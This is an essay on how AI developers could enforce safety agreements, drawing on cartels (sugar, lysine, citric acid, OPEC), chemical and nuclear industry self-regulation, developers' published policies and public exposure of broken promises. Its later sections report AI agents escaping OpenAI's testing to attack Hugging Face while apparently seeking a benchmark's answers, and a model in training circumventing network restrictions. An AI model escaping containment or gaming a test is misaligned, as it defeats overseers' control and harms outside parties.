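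### A court for sugar refiners

The Sugar Institute left an unusually full record of how its members handled accusations of cheating. Fourteen firms with nearly all US cane-sugar refining capacity formed this trade association in December 1927. Louis Placé, a vice president at one of the firms, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. The notes were meant for only about six of his colleagues. Genesove and Mullin (2001) used them in *Rules, Communication and Collusion* to study how the refiners policed each other.

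The Institute fixed the terms of sale, rather than directly fixing prices or market shares, because almost any term could hide a discount. A refiner could, for example, ship good sugar to a favoured customer and invoice it as water-damaged, so members had to report every sale of damaged sugar with its amount, place, reason and price. When the refiners banned one kind of hidden discount, a new one usually appeared, and they met weekly to close these loopholes.

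Members also heard accusations of cheating at these meetings. In March 1929 one refiner, American, accused another, Federal, of secretly cutting its price by loading barges free of charge. Federal replied that "free on board" included the loading. In another case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove that the refiner Godchaux had sold sugar to a forbidden broker. Placé examined it and decided that it only reflected Godchaux's method of bookkeeping, and the Institute told the members about the mistake. Placé didn't doubt that the broker would end up selling the sugar, but he had no proof.

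Firms in Green and Porter's model punish the innocent to keep everyone honest. The refiners did the opposite, tolerating some cheating to avoid punishing by mistake. What they did after establishing a breach depended on its scale:

| Breach | Usual response |
|---|---|
| A single secret discount | The refiner confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, then stopped, and nobody punished it |
| A lasting or open breach of one rule | The others broke the same rule to the same degree |
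| Widespread cheating on many rules, which happened only in the South | Members threatened to suspend the whole code in the region |

The refiners even made it routine to match one kind of concession. Customers were supposed to take delivery within 30 days, and a refiner could favour them by allowing more time. The Institute therefore circulated weekly reports of each member's undelivered sugar. For a short time, as soon as the reports showed one refiner falling behind, the others were free to extend their own deadlines to match.

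A refiner that retaliated on its own risked looking like a cheat. When Godchaux withheld its records from the Institute's auditors because a competitor was breaking the rules, the other members disapproved. They thought Godchaux was entitled to meet the competition, but only openly. Such rules delayed retaliation, but they also made members less likely to mistake a punishment for a new breach.

The refiners met weekly and could renegotiate each time, which McCutcheon's theory suggests should weaken their threats. Genesove and Mullin found no case in which a member retracted a threat or bargained its way out of a punishment, and the refiners never proposed meeting less often. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because members that expected to forgive each other might have avoided threatening anything severe, and the punishments were mild. Genesove and Mullin accept that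 renegotiation could help explain the mildness, but they think the refiners' brokers were a more important reason. Brokers earned a commission on every sale, so they had their own motive to offer secret discounts, and a refiner could not easily tell them to follow the rules one week and ignore them the next.

The mild approach worked fairly well for the refiners. Their profit margin as a share of the price more than doubled, to about three quarters of what Genesove and Mullin consider a realistic monopoly benchmark. Outsiders took advantage of the higher prices, and imports of refined sugar rose from less than half a percent of US consumption to 6% in the Institute's first year and almost 15% by 1933.

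Developers could copy the refiners' hearings more safely than the practice of matching a competitor's violations. A refiner that matched a competitor's late deliveries endangered nobody, but if one developer skips a dangerous-capability test and its competitors respond by skipping it too, they are again racing at the expense of the precautions the agreement was meant to protect.

### Making the cheat pay

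Some cartels punished only the member that cheated. In the early 1990s, five companies controlled the market for lysine, an additive in animal feed. Each had a yearly sales quota, and an executive at Ajinomoto, the largest of them, collected everyone's monthly sales figures. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less than theirs. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe a similar system in the market for citric acid, where Swiss auditors checked the figures. In November 1991, that cartel decided that one member, Haarmann and Reimer, had to buy 7,000 tons from a competitor, and the company apparently did so.

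Cartels have made members pay for exceeding their quotas since at least the 1920s. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country's producers paid $4 into a common fund for each ton above their quota and received $2 for each ton below it. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) reviews about 20 European Commission decisions and finds that some cartels used purchases between members as compensation. *Balancing the Conspiracy's Books* explains that cartels liked this method because a purchase looks less suspicious than a cash transfer, gives competitors an excuse to meet, and takes surplus product off the market.

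As in the example of the two developers, compensation gives the injured companies a reason to insist on the punishment. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) presents an earlier model, in which firms can see each other's sales but not their prices. In that model, punishments that treat every firm alike could not sustain any collusion, but payments from firms that oversold to firms that undersold could.

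In their 2011 model, such payments remove the incentive to cut prices. Suppose each of five firms pays $1 to each of the other four for every ton it sells. A firm that takes a one-ton sale from a competitor pays $4 and loses the $1 the competitor would have paid it, so the sale costs it an extra $5.

But a firm can save money by reporting fewer sales than it made. Ajinomoto, whose own executive compiled the lysine figures, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 5% of its 1992 quota. Another member, Cheil, admitted giving the others misleading figures. In the model, the firms deter this by making the cartel more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. The scheme therefore still includes price wars, but only to make firms report honestly and pay what they owe.

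A low total can also mean that demand was weak, so the scheme works only if demand is fairly predictable. With five firms, and demand equally likely to be at any level between a minimum and a maximum, the maximum can be at most two thirds higher than the minimum. Harrington and Skrzypacz think this is realistic for commodities such as lysine. They acknowledge that there is little evidence of cartels explicitly discussing when they would collapse. Even the steel agreement did not specify what would happen if a member refused to pay its fine.

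These cases are a biased sample. The authorities caught the lysine and citric acid cartels, and nobody knows how similar they were to cartels that stayed hidden. Written quotas, audits and payments between competitors leave evidence, while a cartel that relied on an unspoken threat would be much harder to convict, so prosecuted cases probably make compensation look more common than it was. Levenstein and Suslow's survey reduces this problem by including cartels that operated legally and left public records, but historians prefer to study cartels that lasted. Agreements that collapsed after a few weeks, perhaps because everybody cheated, often left no records.

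### The oil price war of 2020

Levenstein and Suslow excluded cartels run by governments, such as the oil exporters' group OPEC, because governments have political aims and other means of enforcement. But an oil dispute is one of the clearest recent examples of a return to competition followed by quick renegotiation.

Saudi Arabia, Russia and other exporters had been limiting production together since 2017. On 6 March 2020, as the pandemic reduced demand, Russia refused a proposal to cut a further 1.5 million barrels a day. Brent crude, the international benchmark, closed that day at about $45 a barrel. Saudi Arabia responded over the weekend by cutting its April prices by several dollars a barrel, and soon announced it would supply 12.3 million barrels a day, up from less than 10 million. On 9 March, Brent fell 24% to about $34, and by 18 March it was below $25.

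On 12 April, after US President Trump had pressed both governments to settle, the exporters agreed to cut production by 9.7 million barrels a day from the beginning of May. The price war had lasted just over five weeks. Prices stayed very low for some time because the pandemic had reduced demand much further and storage was filling up. On 20 April, the main US oil price closed at about −$37 a barrel.

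The dispute was a breakdown in bargaining rather than a case of secret overproduction. Russia had refused to accept a new quota, and the existing limits were due to expire at the end of March. Even so, Saudi Arabia's response shows that a member will sometimes carry out a threat that costs it a great deal of money.

It is harder to judge whether the punishment worked. Russia accepted a much larger cut in April than the one it had rejected in March, but by then it would have wanted a large cut anyway. The quick settlement fits the theory that parties will abandon a punishment that hurts them both. The threat was not necessarily empty, though, since five weeks of collapsing prices can be very expensive. An AI developer would have less to fear from five weeks of racing, because its competitors might need months to train a better model.

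### The chemical industry's velvet glove

AI developers' aims are closer to those of companies that agree on safety than to those of cartels. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990, only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that such codes have appeared only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

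In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The association had roughly 180 members, who produced most of the industry's output. The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. It required an "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

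Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. A member of its board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It offered help to companies that were making slow progress, and relied on embarrassment at its many meetings to make them improve.

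To test whether the gentle approach worked, King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 that US factories had to report to the government. They found that members improved more slowly than non-members. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison cannot prove that membership made any of them worse, but it is strong evidence that shared values and gentle pressure were not enough.

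King and Lenox suggest why a code without penalties may attract the wrong companies. A careless company that joins looks much like a careful one, so it gains a better reputation without doing the work. In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) distinguishes this problem from that of companies reducing their efforts after joining because nobody checks. Expulsion could help with both, but only if the association could tell good performance from bad, and a signed self-assessment is poor evidence of either. In *Policing Pollution*, an Australian study, Cunningham (1994) had already identified similar weaknesses in the programme.

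The industry later tightened its rules. It responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report as evidence that his research with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care. He concludes that effective programmes have impartial checks and use outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, to discipline their members.

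Like the early version of Responsible Care, the White House Accord requires companies to have controls but does not specify what the controls must achieve. It does, however, require an external auditor, which the chemical companies went without for more than a decade.

### Nuclear operators and Peach Bottom

American nuclear operators built a stricter system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect every plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO disciplined its members. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all.

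| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed a company | The company itself | Inspectors from the institute |
| Who compared the results | The trade association, with no outside check | The chief executives of all the operators, at a private meeting |
| What a poor performer faced | Offers of help and possible embarrassment | Pressure from other chief executives, trouble with its insurer and possible exposure to the regulator |

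INPO kept its ratings confidential, which made operators more willing to be frank with its inspectors. But at an annual meeting, it showed each chief executive how his plants compared with everyone else's. The operators also insured their plants through a mutual company they owned. It took INPO's assessments into account, so a badly run plant could cost its owner money even if the owner didn't mind the embarrassment.

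Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of this pressure. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company then drew up a recovery plan, which INPO considered inadequate. In January 1988, INPO's president told the company that its senior management was at fault, and within months its chairman and president were leaving. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

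Pressure from other operators succeeded only after the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money every day. But the NRC alone might have settled for disciplining the control room staff. INPO knew the industry well enough to blame the executives, and its judgement mattered because the company needed to convince the NRC that it had changed.

INPO could also bring in the regulator. King and Lenox report that it had twice revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Members may stop being frank with an industry body that does this often, but two referrals in about 20 years were apparently enough to make the threat credible.

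Nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because in the 1980s most of them were regional monopolies that did not compete for the same customers. They lost little by helping another operator run its plant safely, and they gained no sales by reporting that operator to the regulator. An AI developer that accuses a competitor may be trying to win customers, and other developers will have reason to suspect that motive.

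### From tons of lysine to AI models

The more successful punishments fell mainly on the offender and did the punishers little harm. The citric acid producers that had kept to their quotas sold more, and the nuclear operators could put pressure on Philadelphia Electric without running their own plants less safely. In both cases someone other than the accused had checked the facts, and the offender could regain its standing by paying or reforming. A harsher consequence also remained possible in each case, the collapse of the cartel in the first and a regulator's order in the second.

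An AI agreement has no unit as easy to count as a ton of citric acid, which is the same product every year. The closest substitute is probably the computing power used in training. Developers could set quotas for it and have auditors check them, but more efficient methods would let a company build a more capable model within the same quota. The members would therefore have to renegotiate the limits repeatedly, and bargaining problems ended many more of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies than cheating did.

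The small number of frontier developers should make agreement easier. The lysine and citric acid cartels each had five members, the same as the number of AI developers in the White House Accord. With so few members, each can watch the others closely, and a payment from one makes a noticeable difference to the rest. But a single large company can end the agreement by refusing to take part. In 1990, producers of the pesticide aluminium phosphide tried to fix prices, but their cartel collapsed within the year because one major producer would not cooperate.

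The greatest difference is that a developer may be unable to give back what it gained by cheating. A company that sold 7,000 tons too much could buy 7,000 tons the next year, which restored the balance almost exactly. A developer that trained a forbidden model could hand over computing time or money, but its researchers would still know how they had built the model. Sharing the model with competitors could remove the developer's lead, but it would also give several companies a system the agreement was supposed to keep out of use.

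Enforcement would also have to be faster. The citric acid producers settled their accounts a year late, and INPO spent years trying to persuade Philadelphia Electric before the regulator acted. Those delays were tolerable because neither offence gave the company a growing lead. A developer might use a forbidden model to build its successor within a year, so the auditors would need the power to stop the model's use while the members decided the penalty.

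## What developers' own policies say about returning to racing

The sugar refiners could expect that if one of them openly broke a rule, the others would break it to the same degree. AI developers have given each other much less reason to expect a particular response. Some make their own caution depend on what competitors do, but that is not necessarily a threat. A company makes a threat to deter a competitor from cheating, so the competitor needs to know in advance what will happen. A company that adds an exit clause to its policy only wants to be free of its own promise if a competitor becomes a problem. It may drop the same safeguards as a company carrying out a threat, but it gains nothing by committing to do so.

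### OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" danger level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

One section deals with a competitor that develops or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that type of capability. It must also meet three conditions:

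- It concludes that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI argues that its safeguards prevent less harm once someone else has released an equally dangerous system. This is an argument for an exit clause. The word "could" leaves OpenAI free to do nothing, so a competitor can't predict from the clause how OpenAI will respond.

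The conditions are sensible for avoiding a race to the bottom, but they also make the clause a poor deterrent. A return to racing hurts a defector partly by making a disaster more likely, and OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if doing so barely raises the danger. The competitor would therefore face little extra risk. It would lose some of its advantage in speed or cost, but it would keep the rest because OpenAI has to remain the more careful of the two.

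OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, advises on safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but the framework gives no outsider a vote. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor improves. The competitor therefore has less reason to reform than a firm in Abreu's scheme, where cooperation resumes after the punishment.

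This clause is easier to observe than most because OpenAI must acknowledge a change, but a competitor's conduct can also influence OpenAI less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models and their known safeguards. A careless release by another developer could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may redact or summarize it.

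OpenAI announced the clause in April 2025, writing "we may adjust our requirements" and then summarizing the conditions. Critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI's current policy may not last much longer. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor that skipped such monitoring could spend that computing power on better models, so OpenAI has an incentive to keep some way out of its own requirements. On 1 September, it was still using the framework to classify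 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. It does not seem to have published a replacement by early December.

Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warning that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under that wording, it could hold off on adopting the protocols because other developers were slow to do so, even if none of them had broken a promise.

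### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its offer to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This exit depends on Anthropic's position in the race, not on anyone's misconduct. A competitor can trigger it just by catching up, even if it is more careful than Anthropic. Since behaving well would not prevent the exit, the policy gives competitors no additional reason to do so.

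Four months later, in June 2026, Anthropic made the opposite offer in *When AI builds itself*, which discusses AI systems that might design their own successors. It proposes building systems that would let developers verify a worldwide slowdown. If those systems existed, Anthropic writes, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

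This is an offer for developers to move together from racing to restraint. It would become something like a threat only after a pause had begun, because the condition would no longer be met as soon as one developer resumed, and the others could then expect Anthropic to resume as well.

A joint pause is difficult to reach. If every developer waits until the others have verifiably paused, nobody will pause first, so they would have to start together. A single refusal is also enough to release Anthropic from its offer. If four other developers each had an 80% chance of joining, independently of one another, all four would join only 41% of the time. The offer is also a forecast of what Anthropic would do, which is easier to abandon than a promise.

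Anthropic acknowledges most of the difficulties. It writes that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its own offer leaves all three open. It adds that developers can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues could inherit the lead. It gives this as a reason for not pausing alone, which would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wants.

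Critics doubted that Anthropic would ever have to act on the offer. The blog Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one competitor would always refuse. Fortune considered a coordinated pause unlikely while three of the main developers were approaching stock market listings, and reported that Anthropic had filed its own confidential paperwork a week earlier. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE thought the article was more strategic marketing than a concrete attempt to restrain developers, though he agreed that a pause without strict verification would let other countries take the lead.

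The critics are right that the offer requires nothing of Anthropic today. But the demand for proof is reasonable, because a company that paused without verification could lose its position to a competitor that cheated. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by stating which developers would have to join and what evidence it would accept. A competitor could then test whether the offer was sincere by meeting those conditions.

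### The announcements of 30 November

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The postponement did not depend on competitors. It gives Anthropic at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress was not satisfactory by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

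He called six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would be almost half of a three-month lead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports, from the notes to Amodei's essay, that the real loss is probably smaller because smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

Anthropic also introduced a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and suggests that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The rule does not appear to stop researchers from using the previous model in the meantime, so it should set them back by less than two weeks.

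Neither measure includes a threat, so a competitor that carries on at full speed gains ground on Anthropic and provokes no response. The essay also makes the June offer harder to interpret. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise does not depend on competitors, but only Anthropic can say when its beliefs have changed. A competitor considering a joint pause might reasonably ask whether the June offer still stands.

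On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. It also called for proof of sufficient safeguards before developers go beyond successive levels of capability, but it set no level. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was in some ways more definite. It raised the possibility that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capability, with a new organization to back the agreement.

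| Policy | What triggers a change | Who judges | How it ends | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on competitors | A competitor's dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's chief executive, subject to the board | No rule for restoring safeguards | OpenAI's public acknowledgement |
| Anthropic's June offer | A verified slowdown by the other frontier developers | Not specified | Not specified | The slowdown itself, if verification works |
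| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's own safety standard | Anthropic | When Anthropic is satisfied | The announcement and investor filings |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | A new model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | After 14 days, for each model | No published record |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Capability levels that nobody has set | Not specified | Limits rise as confidence in safety grows | OpenAI's published measure of progress |

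### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw Anthropic's original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides which research counts as capabilities research and which as safety research, and it has not said that anyone will check which projects use the new model.

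The case against the delay is weaker than the case against the 14-day rule. Anthropic had already disclosed in its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had recently postponed pretraining for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even the blog Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. The blog objects that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a business risk and later to the public as leadership on safety. Investors did not seem to regard it as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, although the announcement may not explain the whole rise, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

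Outside evaluators have started to gain access to AI companies. The non-profit METR, which tests AI models, spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other organizations. Such evaluators could record when a training run starts, or inspect a log of the projects that used a new model in its first 14 days. Anthropic would give up little by publishing the evaluators' confirmation of these facts.

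Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough and wants a law to bind every frontier developer. He also argues that one company's restraint spreads to others through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This would reward restraint without requiring anyone to punish a defector.

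Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic. His larger objection is that Anthropic, by staying at the front, sets an example that pushes others to race on capabilities as well as safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it calls "a real competitive cost", and says it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether competitors apply comparable standards. To make progress easier to compare, it has decided to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. Without a common test, a competitor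 could dispute any accusation based on perplexity.

### Has anyone returned to racing?

No frontier developer appears to have publicly dropped a restraint because a named competitor had broken one. OpenAI has not announced any use of its clause. Its September pause lasted 11 days and began after a model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The decisions to pause and to resume both concerned OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic's February policy change is closer to a return to racing, but Anthropic was responding to competition in general and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

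This record is weak evidence about what developers would do after a real defection, because they had hardly any joint commitments to break. It suggests that they would rather loosen their own rules than denounce a competitor. A company that controls its own safety policy can revise it at any time, without proving that another company did wrong or risking an argument over who cheated first. But competitors can't tell whether the company is punishing a defection or simply wants to go faster.

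## Public exposure of broken safety promises

Anyone with evidence that an AI developer broke a safety promise can publish it, so exposure can work even though developers seldom denounce each other. Customers, recruits, investors, insurers and officials then decide whether to punish the developer.

### How exposure is meant to hurt

Customers can buy from another developer. Researchers can resign or turn down job offers, which matters because few people know how to build frontier models. Investors can pay less for shares if they expect lawsuits or accidents, and insurers can raise premiums, as the nuclear operators' mutual insurer could. Officials can open investigations, and a company that lied about its safety measures may face legal penalties.

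The threat to publish evidence is fairly credible because publishing burdens the punisher much less than a return to racing would, and it doesn't make AI more dangerous. But customers may not act on the evidence. A customer that leaves a careless developer pays the full cost of switching while everyone shares the benefit, so customers have the same reason to free-ride as companies that leave punishment to others.

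The harm from exposure also has to last. In the two-developer example, with δ at 0.8, a company gains 2 by cheating. If it then loses 0.5 every year from exposure, a sixth of what it gets from restraint, the losses add up to 2 in today's terms and just cancel the gain. If customers forget after a year, the company has to lose 2.5 in that one year to cancel the gain.

### Who can expose a developer

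Rival developers understand the technology best, but they also benefit from accusing a competitor. In July 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI publicly criticized xAI for releasing its model Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests. xAI published one the following month. Both men wrote as individual researchers, and neither company made a formal complaint.

Employees know more than any rival about what happens inside their company, and they risk more by talking about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so he could criticize the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told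 him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three fired employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whichever account is true, OpenAI's remaining employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders.

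Outside evaluators can publish criticism that a company would not write about itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other objections, METR said Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants. Campaign groups and journalists usually have less access, but they have less to lose if a developer stops talking to them.

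### Accusations and answers

OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI closed the team that week and said it was integrating the work into its other research. In July, Democratic senators asked the company what it was doing to meet its public commitments on safety, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

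In the same month as Leike's resignation, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. After the deadline, the campaign group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. xAI had published only a draft, and the revised version it promised within three months took about six.

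Google had a framework but was slow to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released the model in March 2025 and published a model card, a short document on the model's abilities and tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. It had also described the March release as experimental. The commitments included transparency but no deadline for reporting on each new model, so Google could plausibly claim that it had complied.

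Publicity may have sped up the release of some of these documents. But supplying a document late takes little effort, and neither Google nor xAI had to withdraw a model or delay the next one.

In February 2026, the Midas Project said OpenAI seemed to have released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity risk, without the special safeguards its Preparedness Framework requires at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI answered that they are required only if the model can also operate independently for long periods, and that this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged having no definitive test for such independence. California's attorney general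 would not say whether his office was investigating.

OpenAI had written the promise, interpreted it and chosen the tests that showed it had complied. Critics could say the text looked clear to them, but a customer without time to read it had little reason to believe one side over the other. Exposure works much better when a promise specifies in advance what would count as breaking it.

### Scorecards

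Some researchers have tried to replace such arguments with scores. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the promises 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each question where its own publications showed it had done what it promised. The evidence ran to the end of 2024.

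The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing any proof. A zero for security is therefore weak evidence of a breach, particularly since companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret. Their method also excluded leaks and press reports, so a company could improve its score by publishing more without behaving any better.

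Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement instead. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute published only their average grades. The institute, a campaign group, says it wants to create "reputational pressure". Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, which eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives as 2.66 out of 4. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

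The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, yet they hold the top four places. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also the top three in the previous edition, with grades of C+ or C, according to Fortune (2025). The experts grade a company's safety work as a whole, so a developer can break an important promise and still rank above competitors that never made one. To deter defection, a scorecard would have to report broken promises separately.

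### What the Hugging Face incident cost OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face brought OpenAI far more publicity than any of these disputes. The agents escaped in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions so they could avoid solving the tasks. The investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

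This was an accident, and OpenAI broke no restraint agreement. The aftermath is evidence of how much bad publicity can harm a developer, but it doesn't show how competitors would treat a company that cheated them.

Officials reacted most strongly. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, California sued the company, calling its safety promises deceptive. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has yet ruled on the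 state's claims.

OpenAI also paused some training, cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after further incidents, and postponed its stock market listing. Its executives have signalled a listing in early 2027, and Altman cited safety concerns when he called September an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). These delays are expensive, but OpenAI might have chosen some of them even if the attack had stayed secret, because its models had escaped its control.

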